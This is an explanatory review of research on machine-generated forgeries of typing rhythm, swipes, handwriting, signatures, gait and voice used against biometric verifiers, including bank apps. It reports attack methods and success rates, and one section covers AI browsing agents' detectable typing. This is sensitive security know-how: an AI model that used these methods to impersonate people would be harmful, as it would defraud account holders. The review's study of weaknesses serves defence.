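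Ballard and colleagues concluded that finding and training good forgers took too much time and money for routine security testing, so they wrote software to produce the forgeries.

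## Experiments with machine-generated typing and touch

Typing is one of the easiest traits for software to imitate, because a typing verifier works from a list of times, which a program can generate directly. Tey and colleagues' volunteers practised for at least half an hour to learn to hit the keys at the right moments, but a program only needs the right times. Most experiments on generated typing therefore measure how well software can estimate a person's rhythm and how much information about that person it needs.

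### What a typing verifier compares

Typing verifiers work mainly with hold times and the gaps between keys. *BeCAPTCHA-Type* (DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, 2022) calculated both for 136 million keystrokes typed by 168,000 people in an online study. Hold times follow a bell curve. The gaps have a long tail, because people sometimes pause, and some are negative, because fast typists press the next key before releasing the last one.

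The gaps differ much more between people than the hold times do. In *SapiPin* (Antal and Buza, 2023), 112 volunteers typed six-digit PINs on their own phones. Hold times averaged 77 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 22, and gaps averaged 270 with a standard deviation of 267.

A fixed-text check takes place at login, while a free-text check can continue afterwards (*TempCharBERT*, 2024). Fixed text usually gives fewer errors because people vary less when they type the same keys in the same order, but DeAlcala and colleagues note that neural networks have brought the EER for free text below 5%. An attacker has less to learn for a fixed text. An eight-character password has eight hold times and seven gaps between keys, so the attacker needs 15 good estimates, whereas getting past a free-text check that runs all day takes a rhythm for everything they type.

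One common method for fixed text is the scaled Manhattan distance. It takes the difference between each new timing and the person's average, divides it by how much that timing usually varies for that person, and adds up the results:

distance = |x₁ − m₁| / v₁ + |x₂ − m₂| / v₂ + …

Here x is the new timing, m is the person's average and v is the usual variation. The system accepts the sample if the distance is below a threshold.

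### Typing like a human and typing like one person

In an invented example, an attacker has two customers' passwords but has never seen either customer type. The attacker submits each password with the rhythm of an average typist. The verifier measures only three gaps between keystrokes, in milliseconds.

| | First gap | Second gap | Third gap | Usual variation of each gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
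| Attacker's average rhythm | 150 | 200 | 180 | |
| Customer A | 160 | 190 | 185 | 20 |
| Customer B | 300 | 420 | 280 | 40 |

The attacker's distance from customer A is 10/20 + 10/20 + 5/20, or 1.25, and from customer B it is 150/40 + 220/40 + 100/40, or 11.75. When a customer's own gaps are all off by their usual amount, the distance is 3, so the bank might set the threshold at 4. The attacker would then get into A's account but not B's.

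Reports on generated typing often confuse typing like a human with typing like a particular person. A program that types like a human can fool a bot detector, which checks whether any person could have produced the timings. To fool a verifier, the program must type like the specific customer, or the customer must happen to type like most people. An attacker may also have only partial knowledge of how the target types. *Dataset of Human-written and Synthesized Samples of Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (González, 2022) contains real sentences alongside forgeries of the same text, made with different amounts of knowledge about the real typist.

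### Imitations built from other people's typing

Early results were reassuring. *Keystroke-Dynamics Authentication Against Synthetic Forgeries* (2010) tested a verifier on 20 users against two series of simulated bots and concluded that it was robust to these forgeries. Antal and Buza think a closely related 2012 paper, also with 20 users, got its good result because the attack was weak. That paper's bots drew the times between keystrokes from a bell curve, which real times do not follow.

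In *Examining a Large Keystroke Biometrics Dataset for Statistical-Attack Openings*, Serwadda and Phoha (2013) analysed the typing of more than 3,000 people, collected over two years, and used the common patterns to attack three of the best password verifiers of the time. The attacker had nothing from the target except the password. Compared with ordinary impostors, the attack raised the average equal error rate (EER) by between 28.6% and 84.4%. These are relative increases, so an EER of 10% would rise to between about 13% and 18%. The attack did more damage when the typed string was short, and it affected some users much more than others.

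They concluded that researchers should stop judging password verifiers by zero-effort impostors. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a proposal for a login system, still recommends flight time as a strong biometric on the grounds that it is hard to imitate accurately.

In *On the Effectiveness of Sensor-enhanced Keystroke Dynamics Against Statistical Attacks* (Stanciu, Spolaor and colleagues, 2016), a similar attack on phones had a larger effect. Twenty students typed the passwords "internet" and "satellite" 20 times each on the same model of phone, and the phone also recorded its own movement. For each student, the researchers built about 350 forgeries from the most common values in the other students' data. They tested 16 versions of the verifier, which used typing times, motion data, or both.

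| What the verifier used | EER against ordinary impostors | EER against forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Typing times | 8.5% to 10.2% | 31.5% to 50.6% |
| Motion of the phone | 0.1% to 0.7% | 0.2% to 3.9% |
| Both | 0.1% to 0.9% | 0.2% to 14.9% |

An EER of 50% is no better than chance. The table shows the attack at its strongest because the researchers reported the most damaging settings for each verifier. They also assumed a machine that could reproduce any pattern perfectly.

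The motion data was hard to forge. A phone's movement provides dozens of measurements, and a combination of common values for all of them rarely matches a particular person. Some verifiers were much easier to fool when they used typing times as well as motion, probably because a good score on the easily forged typing times made up for a bad score on motion. But the attacker knew only how other people move their phones. The experiment did not test a thief who had the target's own motion data, which an app on her phone could have collected.

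An attacker can also look for typists who resemble many others. In *Synthetic forgery attack against continuous keystroke authentication systems* (2018), researchers at the University at Buffalo searched a large dataset for people who were good at passing as others and built a "master key" from their typing. The abstract reports that the forgeries weakened recognition but includes no figures, so it is evidence that the idea can work but gives little indication of how well.

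In their PIN study, Antal and Buza trained three kinds of machine-learning generator on data from 55 of the volunteers and used the output to attack 56 others. The attacker knew each target's PIN but not their typing rhythm. The verifier used the scaled Manhattan method and was trained on eight genuine entries per person. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a genuine entry scores better than a forged one, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The AUCs were 0.89, 0.90 and 0.98, so even against the best forgeries the genuine entry scored better about nine times out of ten.

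Slow typists were the hardest for the strongest generator to imitate, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.88 for fast typists. The invented example suggests that this is because most people type a PIN quickly, so a typical rhythm is far from a slow typist's. The difference was smaller with a second generator and absent with the third, and only 13 of the volunteers were slow, so the finding needs a larger test. Antal and Buza don't report how real strangers scored. Their generators produced typical rhythms for PINs in general, so a stranger who typed the stolen PIN by hand might have done just as well.

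DeAlcala and colleagues had by far the most data, building their generators from the typing of 100,000 people, but they tested only whether the output looked human. A detector trained only on human typing was right 43% to 56% of the time, which is about chance. When detectors also trained on generated samples, the best were right nearly every time, although one that scored 100% on the generator it had trained on fell to 51% on another. The study didn't test imitation of particular typists, so its results can't show how often a generated rhythm would get an attacker into someone's account.

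These attacks are easy to repeat because the attacker compiles the statistics once and after that needs only another stolen password. An attack with a low average success rate can still be useful to a criminal with 10,000 passwords, because it will open the accounts of people who type in the most common way. The studies mostly report equal error rates, which don't show this. The victim compromise rate, the share of targeted people for whom at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds, would show it better. The number of attempts matters a lot. Monaco and Tappert (2016), in *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation*, note that one such attack works well on short strings but assumes that the system allows several tries.

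### Imitations built from the target's own typing

An attacker who has recorded the target's typing does much better. Stanciu and colleagues describe an experiment by Rahman, Balagani and Phoha, who used keystrokes captured by a keylogger to forge typing for a verifier that monitors people continuously. The equal error rates (EERs) ranged from 43.0% to 96.5%. At the top of that range, the forgeries nearly always fitted the owner's template better than the owner's own typing did.

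Stanciu and colleagues left such attacks out of their own tests, because an attacker who can log every key has already taken over the computer. This objection is sound for a check on a work computer but weaker for a bank's website, since the attacker may have recorded the customer's typing somewhere else. Attackers can also use incomplete recordings. Monaco and Tappert describe an attack that works from the times of a person's key presses, with some of the keys unknown. It estimates the missing rhythm partly from the keyboard layout, because people take longer to move between keys that are far apart. Some users were more vulnerable to it than others.

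*Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack* (Eizaguirre-Peral, Segurola-Gil and Zola, 2022) describes a neural network trained to produce one person's rhythm for typing whole words. The target had typed at most 15 short sentences, or roughly a thousand keystrokes. The verifier, another neural network, judged whether two sequences of 15 characters came from the same person. When the researchers compared 20 real sequences by the target with 20 generated ones, the verifier scored 0.945 with the generated words in their original order and 0.950 with the words in random order. They took this to mean that the verifier could not tell the forgeries from the target's own typing. When they compared the forgeries with other people's typing, it scored 0.975 and 0.955, which they took to mean that the forgeries resembled only the target's typing.

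This is a direct attempt to imitate one person's typing, and a thousand keystrokes is only about a few short emails' worth. But the study had only one target, whose typing may have been unusually easy to copy. The researchers trained the verifier on only 25 people, a tiny fraction of the number in Stragapede and colleagues' competition. They don't report how often it recognised the target's own typing, so there is no baseline for the scores. They also trained the generator on the same typing they compared its output with, including the same words, which is easier than producing her rhythm for a text she has never typed.

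This approach also takes more work per target than current voice cloning, because Eizaguirre-Peral and colleagues had to train a generator for one person. The training probably takes little computing, but someone has to collect that person's typing first.

### From generated numbers to an accepted login

Almost all these experiments compared lists of numbers on the researchers' own computers, and none involved logging in to a bank. For typing on a website, turning such numbers into real keystrokes is a fairly small step, since bots can produce precisely timed keystrokes, a fact Serwadda and Phoha take as their starting point. A service in use may still notice an unfamiliar device or lock the account after a few failures, and the experiments included neither of these defences.

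A bigger problem is that the verifiers were old. Most of them compared timings with a person's averages or with that person's most similar past sample. None of the experiments above attacked a neural network as accurate as the best in Stragapede and colleagues' competition. Such a network would probably stop many attacks that use average rhythms, since it tells strangers apart so well. It is less clear whether it would stop a generator that has data on the target, given how badly Mor and colleagues' face matcher did against generated faces.

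In one of the few experiments in which a machine performed the gesture, Serwadda, Phoha and three colleagues trained a Lego robot to swipe on a touchscreen. Schneier (2016) reprints the abstract of their paper in *Hacking Gesture-Based Security*. One attack used patterns from a large population, and the other used samples stolen from the victim. Across seven verification methods, the attacks raised the average false acceptance rate up to fivefold compared with ordinary impostors.

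The abstract doesn't give the acceptance rates, but Motherboard's *Lego driven robot programmed to hack touch screen authentication systems* reports that even the most resistant method accepted the robot's general swipes 70% of the time. The system accepted the robot's copies of a victim's swipes up to 90% of the time. The equipment was cheap because the robot's finger was made of Play-Doh. The attacker still needed to put the victim's phone in front of the robot, which limits the attack to one stolen phone at a time.

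*Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic Data Attacks* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tests a check that combines the way someone picks up a phone with a photograph of their face. The researchers created 86 artificial users by pairing one person's pickup gestures with another person's face. The verifier, trained only on samples from the user it was protecting, accepted 89.1% of genuine gestures and 98.2% of genuine faces. The researchers then tested it with four kinds of false sample.

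| False sample | Gestures accepted | Faces accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's real samples | 4.73% | 0.44% |
| Random values from within the user's own range | 0% | 20.93% |
| An average of all 86 users | 0% | 0% |
| Output of a learned generator | 2.44% | 75.34% |

The face check was better than the gesture check at rejecting strangers but far worse at rejecting generated samples. An operator who chose between them by the first row would therefore have chosen wrongly for this attack. The low figure for generated gestures does not prove that gestures are hard to imitate. The generator passed the gesture check less often than random strangers did, which suggests that it had learned the user's movements badly. It also produced only summary measurements of a gesture, without physically moving a phone.

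Combining the two checks still let most forgeries through. When both samples were machine-generated, the system accepted 78.72% of attempts if it merged the measurements before judging them, and 56.63% if it judged each separately and averaged the scores. A good fake face made up for a poor fake gesture. If the system had required both checks to pass, it would have accepted at most 2.44% of these forgeries. It would also have rejected at least 10.9% of genuine attempts, because the gesture check alone rejected that many.

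### AI agents at the keyboard

Language models can now operate a web browser for a user, filling in forms and clicking buttons. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared several such browsing agents with people. Some agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Comet, inserted text into a field without typing it. Others pressed keys, but with delays of tens of milliseconds for Manus, a few milliseconds for Skyvern and Browser Use, and tenths of a millisecond for Claude. Typing was among the most useful signals for telling agents from people.

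Those agents were trying to finish tasks and had no reason to avoid detection. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026), a benchmark for making phone agents' touches look more human, describes current agents as varied in their decisions but mechanical in carrying them out. It also notes a lack of systematic research on how easy they are to detect. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) argues that websites' defences assume all traffic comes from humans or simple bots, and that agents are neither.

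Most studies that generate pointer movements or swipes do so to train bot detectors. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* describes earlier work that did this with mouse movements. *BeCAPTCHA* (2020) did much the same with swipes, using the lengths, angles and speeds of many people's swipes. Such a generator learns how people move in general, so a verifier that checks for one user's movements could still reject its output.

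Agents also create a problem for honest customers. If a customer lets an agent log in to her bank, the typing will not match her template, even though she authorised the login. An operator who wants to allow such agents has to identify the customer some other way, or relax the check and make it easier for an attacker's software to pass.

### Who typed and who composed

Some researchers have proposed using typing rhythm to tell whether a student wrote an essay or copied it from a language model. They divide the standard deviation of the gaps between keystrokes by the average gap. Gaps of 90, 110 and 100 milliseconds give 0.08, which is typical of a typing script, while gaps of 80, 150 and 400 milliseconds give 0.65, which is well within the human range.

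Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, points out that a student can have a language model write an essay and then type it out by hand, which produces a human typing rhythm. He examined other researchers' recordings of 34 people retyping essays written by a language model, and all 34 passed as human. He also generated timings from the general statistics of human typing. Five classifiers that had perfectly separated people from crude automation classified at least 99.8% of these timings as human. The only automated typing in their training data was crude, so a detector trained on better fakes might do better against generated timings, but it would not help against students who retype essays, because their typing is real.

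Condrey also argues mathematically that a detector that sees only timings can learn about authorship only if composing a text and copying it lead to different timings. In practice the rhythms differ somewhat, because writers pause to think. Condrey measures the difference by d, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width and are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below −d/2. Earlier researchers found a d of 1.28 for short fixed phrases, which means an error rate of at least 26%. For the essays, d was only 0.14, so the error rate is at least 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

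The same student would also pass an identity check, since she is the account holder and is typing in her own way. A matching rhythm therefore doesn't prove that she composed the essay. Condrey, who builds keystroke analysis systems, says typing rhythm is still a viable way to check identity, but his experiments did not test that.

He suggests examining how a text changed during writing to find out who composed it. Writers delete clauses, rephrase them and insert words, while people who copy mostly type from start to finish and correct their typing errors. Software could also interrupt the student and ask her to explain a point. The first method requires the school to record every draft, and a patient student could add false starts to a copied essay. The second disturbs honest students while they write.

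## Experiments with machine-generated handwriting and gait

Software can imitate a typing rhythm by producing a short list of times, but it has to produce whole strokes to imitate handwriting and the movement of a whole body to imitate a walk. Researchers have built many programs that copy a person's handwriting, but few have tested the output against a signature check, and most of those tests used scanned images. There is even less evidence on gait. The most successful attacks on phone-based gait checks used walks that people performed on a treadmill, and recent attacks on video systems altered recordings without anyone walking.

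### Images of writing and recordings of the pen

A forger can copy the shape of a signature from any signed letter but has to estimate the speed, pressure and stroke order that a tablet records. Ballard and colleagues' human forgers found timing the hardest to reproduce.

Some handwriting generators produce a picture of a word, and others produce the path of a pen as a series of points. *DiffInk* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2025) generates pen paths for Chinese text. Each point has a position and a label for whether the pen is down, up or at the end of a character. The points don't include pressure, which some signature verifiers use.

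### How a generator copies a style

*Generating Synthetic Data with Diffusion Models for Writer Identification* (Yazbeck, Peer and Fischer, 2026) uses DiffusionPen, an image generator built on a diffusion model, the type that now dominates the field. Its style encoder turns an image of a handwritten word into a list of numbers. The encoder is trained to produce similar lists for words by the same writer and different ones for words by different writers, much as a speaker-verification network learns to separate voices.

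Another part generates the handwriting. It trains on images of real words with random noise added, and learns to predict the noise given the word's text and the writer's style numbers. To produce a new word, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the requested text and the style numbers from five samples of the target's writing.

*SpiS-GAN* (2026) uses a different method to make a generator imitate a writer's style. A classifier predicts who wrote each generated word, and the generator is trained to produce words that the classifier attributes to the writer of the sample. The developers warn that the classifier may do badly with writers outside its training data. This matters to an attacker because the target will rarely be in a public handwriting collection.

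*InkShield* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several newer generators that need only one image of a single word in the target's handwriting, which could come from a scanned form or a homework sheet.

### How often a recogniser names the target

Researchers often judge generated copies of a person's handwriting with a writer recogniser, a network that compares a sample with a set of known writers and names the closest. Xiong and colleagues did this with 161 people who were not in the training data. Each of three generators wrote 80 words in each person's style, and two recognisers named the writer. Random guessing would be right 0.6% of the time. Yazbeck and colleagues tested DiffusionPen on 310 people whose writing it had trained on, and Pan and colleagues tested their generator on 100 people it had not trained on.

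| Generator and study | Sample of the target's writing | Target in training data | Generated writing attributed to the target | Real writing attributed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-DM, Xiong and colleagues | 1 word | No | 11.9% | 72.5% |
| CONSTANT, Xiong and colleagues | 1 word | No | 6.1% | 72.5% |
| DiffusionPen, Xiong and colleagues | 5 words | No | 6.0% | 72.5% |
| DiffusionPen, greyscale images, Yazbeck and colleagues | 5 words | Yes | 9.2% | 94.3% |
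| DiffusionPen, black-and-white images, Yazbeck and colleagues | 5 words | Yes | 78.2% | 82.9% |
| DiffInk, pen movement, Pan and colleagues | A short stretch of writing | No | 77.4% | Not reported |

Xiong and colleagues averaged their rates over the two recognisers. One-DM did about 19 times better than guessing but far worse than the real writers.

DiffusionPen's rate was 13 times higher in one row than in another. Having the target in the training data probably explains only part of the difference, because the same generator reached just 9.2% on greyscale images. Yazbeck and colleagues suggest that a greyscale recogniser relies partly on the ink and the pen, which the generator does not reproduce, whereas a black-and-white recogniser must rely on the strokes. Xiong and colleagues also used greyscale images, so the wrong ink may partly explain their low rates. Ink would be poor protection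 for a bank, since a customer may sign with any pen.

Yazbeck and colleagues also trained a black-and-white recogniser only on generated words. It correctly identified the writers of real words 73.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a recogniser trained on real words. The generated words must therefore have contained most of the information a machine needs to tell these writers apart.

Pan and colleagues retrained five earlier methods for comparison, and these scored between 25.8% and 50.5% on pen movement. Their own generator writes about 58 characters a second, so once it is trained, copying one more person's writing takes negligible computation.

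### From the closest writer to an accepted signature

A recogniser picks the closest match among several writers, but a verifier accepts a sample only if its score against one person's template exceeds a threshold. Suppose a generated word scores 0.55 against the target and no more than 0.40 against anyone else. The recogniser picks the target, but a verifier with a threshold of 0.65 rejects the word. If another word scores 0.70 against the target and 0.72 against somebody else, the recogniser picks the other person, but the verifier accepts the word as the target's.

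Neither Pan and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues tested a verifier or used signatures, so the 77% from the first study is not the rate at which forgeries would get past a bank, and the 12% from the second is not a limit on that rate. A person's signature may also have little in common with their ordinary writing, so a sample of their notes may not help much in forging it.

An attacker may not need to generate a forgery when a check uses only images. *AuthSig* (2025) addresses the reuse of scanned signatures in paperless offices, where someone can copy the image of a genuine signature into another document. Software that checks only for resemblance would have no basis for rejecting the copy.

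### Signature images against verifiers

Ngo, Kumar and Cao (2023), in *Deep Generative Attacks and Countermeasures for Data-Driven Offline Signature Verification*, used signature images from 315 people. The images came from the widely used CEDAR set, which covers 55 people, and two larger sets, one in Bengali script and one in Hindi script. They trained a verifier for each person with each of three network designs, using genuine signatures and human forgeries. They tested the verifiers on new human forgeries, on random black and white dots, and on images from two kinds of generator. One was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and rebuild them with variations. The other was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce fakes that get past a second network trained to detect them.

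| Source of the false signatures | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Skilled human forgeries | 0% to 5.5% |
| Variational autoencoder, Bengali and Hindi | 1.1% to 4.3% |
| Variational autoencoder, CEDAR | 19.1% to 24.8% |
| GAN, average | 29.5% |
| Random dots, average | more than 30% |

The last row shows that the verifiers accepted random dots, which imitate nobody, more often than skilled forgeries. The researchers had built their generators from human forgeries, not genuine signatures, and the less a generated image resembled the forgery it started from, the more often it passed. The verifiers had apparently learned what a human forgery looks like and treated many other images as genuine. That is a serious fault, but it means the results in the other rows don't show that the generators had learned anyone's signature. Retraining the verifiers on generated images cut the acceptance of these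 fakes to below 1%.

*Block Induced Signature Generative Adversarial Network (BISGAN)* (2024) describes a similar test against four verifiers and rates generated signatures by how badly the verifiers perform. That measure has the same weakness, because an image can cause a network to make errors without resembling the target's signature.

A developer may have even less to train on than Ngo and colleagues did. De Moura, Sabourin and Cruz (2026) explain in *A Prototypical Signature Approach for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* that real forgeries are rarely available, so developers usually train verifiers to reject other people's genuine signatures instead. The training data then contains no forgeries of any kind.

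*Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-independent Signature Verification* (Bird, 2022) describes a smaller experiment in which two consumer drawing robots copied the same 25 signatures with a pen on paper. The robots cost a fraction of the price of an average smartphone. Bird scanned the copies, and his verifier accepted six of one robot's forgeries (24%) and eight of the other's (32%). It also accepted 297 of 1,000 images from a generative adversarial network.

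Twenty-five signatures are too few to show which robot forged better. The verifier was also weak, since it misjudged about 13% of human signatures, genuine and forged. The robots traced existing signatures, so the experiment shows that a cheap machine can copy a signature onto paper, but not that a model can produce a new one in a particular person's handwriting. The GAN learned to draw signatures in general, and Bird describes its output as mostly generalised clouds of pixels.

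These results may not carry over to newer verifiers or to systems in use. *Self-Supervised Diffusion Models for Handwritten Signature Verification via Ruin Reconstruction* (2026) presents a newer verifier that still wrongly accepted some good forgeries in standard collections, typically ones that matched a detail such as the slant of the strokes. According to *Signature Forgery Detection* (2025), verifiers that do well on one collection of signatures often do worse on another. The signatures of a bank's customers are a new collection, so a verifier's error rates there could differ a lot from the published ones, for both human and machine-generated forgeries.

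### Signatures recorded as pen movement

There is much less evidence on pen movement. Ngo and colleagues left such systems to future work. They mention a pen-movement generator built by other researchers, who did not assess the threat it posed to signature checks.

Bird summarises two older attacks. In one, researchers synthesised signatures from a mathematical analysis of pen paths, and at most 0.04% of their brute-force attempts succeeded. In the other, a group at the Autonomous University of Madrid got past a signature verifier 95% of the time with a hill-climbing attack, which changes a forgery step by step and keeps the changes that raise its score. The attacker must be able to see the scores and make many attempts, both of which a bank can prevent.

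Generated pen movement has also helped defenders. Lai, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *SynSig2Vec*, made synthetic versions of recorded signatures with different amounts of distortion and trained a network to rank them by closeness to the original. The network beat earlier verifiers on two public benchmarks without training on any forgeries. None of these studies tested a recent movement generator against a recent signature verifier, so they don't show how often forgeries made this way would pass.

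### Synthetic gait on video

Video systems usually recognise a walker from the body's silhouette in each frame. Phone systems use the acceleration and rotation of a phone in the walker's pocket. An imitation that works on one may fail on the other. Kumar and colleagues note that some of Mjaaland's trained imitators looked almost exactly like their target, but their sensor readings stayed far from the target's.

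*A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (2022) described physical attacks on gait recognition as relatively unexplored. It also noted that generators could produce convincing single frames but had difficulty making them fit together over time. *Deep Gait Recognition* (2021) covered earlier tests in which GAN-made images and other altered sequences sharply reduced the accuracy of leading recognisers. Lower accuracy may mean only that the system no longer recognises a walker, which is easier to achieve than passing as a chosen person.

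Video generators have since made it much easier to produce coherent movement. In *GaitProtector*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used one to alter recordings of 15 people so that recognisers would mistake them for one of two other people. They built the method so that hospitals and researchers could share recordings without revealing who was walking. They made 120 altered recordings and tested them on three recognisers, never using the recogniser being tested to guide the alterations.

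| Recogniser | Altered recordings matched to the chosen person |
|---|---|
| DeepGaitV2 | 56.7% |
| SwinGait | 53.3% |
| GaitBase | 32.5% |

Each alteration took about three minutes on one data-centre processor, so repeating the method would take little computing time. However, the test used only two targets, and success fell when the two people's recordings differed in camera angle or walking condition, such as wearing a coat. The recognisers also chose the closest match without applying a threshold for acceptance. Nobody walked the altered gaits, so using one against a security camera would require replacing the camera's video.

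Two other projects gave synthetic bodies the walks of real people. *StablePrivacy* (2026) describes software that anonymises video by redrawing the people in it while keeping their poses. One version of a gait recogniser identified walkers 24.7% of the time in the original video and 13.0% of the time in the redrawn video. Another version's rate fell from 22.4% to 12.8%. The recogniser therefore kept about half its accuracy despite the complete change in appearance. *BarbieGait* (2026) presents virtual copies of 521 real people, matched to their body shape, skeleton and movement, each in 100 sets of clothes. The copies are intended for training recognisers. Neither project tested impersonation.

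### Gait measured by a phone

Most attacks on gait checks that use phone sensors have relied on human imitators. In a 2017 experiment by Muaaz and Mayrhofer, described by Kumar and colleagues in 2023, five trained mime artists studied their targets' walks and received live feedback on how close they were. None of them passed, and the system discarded 27% of their attempts as abnormal walking.

Using a treadmill helped people imitate another person's walk more than training in mime did. In a 2020 study, Kumar and colleagues had one person imitate 18 others, guided by sensor measurements instead of by how the walk looked. The average false accept rate rose from 4% for ordinary strangers to 26% for the imitator. He physically walked every imitation and had to train for each target, so each one still took a lot of effort.

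The later collection of 178 treadmill walks by nine people made most of that repeated training unnecessary. Kumar and colleagues tested every walk against verifiers for 55 phone users. On average, the verifiers falsely accepted ordinary strangers 6% of the time and the most successful walk for each user 59% of the time. Verifiers that combined four sensors were hardly safer, as their false accept rate rose from 3% to 52%.

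When verifiers used only the accelerometer, no walk did better than strangers against 11 of the 55 users. The verifiers of the other 44 users accepted the best walk for that user more than half the time, so the victim compromise rate would be about 80% for an attacker with time to try all 178 walks. A thief with a stolen phone would have far fewer attempts, and would need some of the owner's data to guess which walk to use. The researchers also tested recordings, so nobody had to reproduce a chosen walk on demand. However, one person's walks at the same treadmill setting gave similar readings at different times, which suggests that a person could do so.

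Attacks using software-generated sensor data have so far been cruder than imitating a person. *iCTGAN* (2022) addresses attacks that feed random numbers to a gait verifier, and proposes training the verifier on generated data as a defence. These random inputs resemble the random dots that signature verifiers accepted. Kumar and colleagues also mention researchers who grouped recorded walks to find patterns that would pass, then injected those patterns. None of these attacks learns one person's gait from a short sample, as a voice-cloning model learns a voice.

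Kumar and colleagues used only phones in their attacks, although they describe watches as more accurate for recognising gait because a watch always sits at the wrist.

### Why progress differs between traits

One likely reason handwriting generators copy unfamiliar writers so poorly is that the public data comes from too few people. The Qwen team trained its voice model on more than five million hours of speech, and DeAlcala and colleagues had typing data from 168,000 people, but Pan and colleagues trained on only 400 writers. Yazbeck and colleagues used a collection of historical letters with more than four million images of words, but only 796 people wrote them. A model can learn from such data how letters look without learning much about how people differ. Voice cloning had a similar shortage in 2018, when Jia and colleagues had about 1,200 voices to train their speech generator. Gait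 collections vary in size. Duan and colleagues used one set of video recordings from 124 people and another from more than 1,000, whereas the 2023 phone study had 55 users.

Attackers also need a sample of the signal that the check measures. Images of handwriting are easy to find, and cameras film people walking in most cities, but recordings of pen pressure or the motion of a phone in a pocket are rarely public. The treadmill collection partly avoided this problem by using other people's walks, much as the statistical attacks on typing used other people's rhythms.

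Requiring a physical performance protects gait better than handwriting. A bank that accepts scanned documents doesn't require one, and a cheap robot can forge a signature on paper. To imitate someone's walk in front of a camera, an attacker needs a body of about the right build. A phone that locks when its carrier's gait changes has similar protection. Kumar and colleagues argue that anyone able to write false data into the phone's authentication software already controls the phone, so a thief without that control has to carry it and walk. A remote service that relies on gait data sent from a phone lacks this protection, because an attacker can send it generated readings.

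## Experiments with cloned voices against voice verification

Researchers have tested imitation more realistically for voices than for typing, handwriting or gait. They have played cloned speech through loudspeakers into the apps that customers use, and one team withdrew money from a bank's cash machine this way. Over the decade these experiments span, the amount of speech an imitator needs from each target has fallen.

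### Early clones failed against newer verifiers

In 2015, Mukhopadhyay, Shirvanian and Saxena of the University of Alabama at Birmingham attacked speaker verification software with an off-the-shelf program that makes one person's speech sound like another's. The program needed a few minutes of the target's speech. For most targets, the verification software rejected fewer than one fake in five.

Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues repeated the attack six years later in *Hello, It's Me* (2021). The older verifier still accepted 90.3% to 98.3% of the fakes. Microsoft's Azure speaker recognition service accepted at most 11.1%, and Resemblyzer, an open-source verifier built on a neural network, accepted none. A success rate therefore applies only to one cloning program against one verifier, and it can fall sharply when the operator changes the verifier.

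Wenger and colleagues then attacked the newer verifiers with newer cloning software, including a public version of the system that Jia and colleagues described in 2018. They assumed the attacker had less than five minutes of each target's speech, and their main test used 30 to 120 seconds. Resemblyzer accepted 50.5% of the clones of 20 speakers from one public collection and every clone of 20 speakers from another. Azure accepted 29.5% of the clones from the first collection and 21.5% from the second. Wenger and colleagues think Resemblyzer did so badly partly because its developers trained it in the same way as the cloning system's network for representing voices.

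In another experiment, 14 volunteers attacked their own accounts with clones of their own voices. Nine of them logged in to WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app, with at least one of six clones. Amazon's Alexa assistant responded to 62.2% of the cloned commands as it would to the real user. But in a few tests, Alexa also gave a different person access to data that only the owner's voice should have unlocked, so some clones may have passed because the check was loose.

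### One recording of less than 15 seconds

In *From One Stolen Utterance*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker much less to work with. The attacker had one recording of the target, less than 15 seconds long, and ran ordinary cloning software without adjusting it. Most of the targets were people whose speech was not in the software's training data. The team, from Zhejiang University in China, presented the study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main conferences in computer security.

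The experiments used five cloning systems. Three turn text into speech: two open-source programs, A and B, and a commercial service that charges about $5 for 30 minutes of audio, or about 28 cents for ten ten-second clips. The other two are open-source voice converters.

The targets were 18 volunteers and 7,182 speakers from six public collections of English speech, with accents including Nigerian, Scottish and Welsh. The researchers generated 469,844 cloned recordings and ran more than 1.3 million trials.

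| What the clones had to fool | People imitated | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Three open-source verifiers | 7,182 | Match the person's template |
| Commercial verifier from the Chinese company iFLYTEK | 469 | Match the person's template |
| WeChat | 18 | Log in |
| App of a national bank | 18 | Approve a transfer or a cash withdrawal |
| Two smart speakers, Amazon Echo and Alibaba's TmallGenie | 18 | Pass as the owner, hear private information, buy something |
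| 30 human listeners | Speakers in 100 pairs of recordings per listener | Sound genuine and sound like the target |

The commercial cloning service imitated only 495 of the speakers on the open-source verifiers, because of limits on the researchers' subscription.

### Results against four verifiers

The next table gives the range of results for each type of cloning system. A speaker counts as a victim if the verifier accepted at least one of ten clones of their voice.

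| Verifier | Text to speech, success per attempt | Text to speech, victims within ten attempts | Voice conversion, success per attempt | Voice conversion, victims within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA (open source) | 80.89% to 91.37% | 95.48% to 98.62% | 11.23% to 32.81% | 36.35% to 76.69% |
| ResNet (open source) | 79.9% to 96.59% | 95.22% to 99.36% | 11.76% to 38.5% | 35.29% to 80.82% |
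| Resemblyzer (open source) | 74.18% to 86.39% | 93.60% to 96.73% | 3.91% to 49.97% | 13.03% to 86.31% |
| iFLYTEK (commercial) | 67.92% to 81.05% | 91.90% to 98.51% | 27.21% to 41.95% | 42.43% to 88.27% |

Program A had the highest rate, 96.59% against ResNet. Text to speech is also the easier kind of cloning to use, because the attacker only has to type the words. Against Resemblyzer, the 2025 rates fall between the 50.5% and 100% that Wenger and colleagues measured. However, the 2025 attacks needed at most half as much speech and were tested on thousands of people instead of 40.

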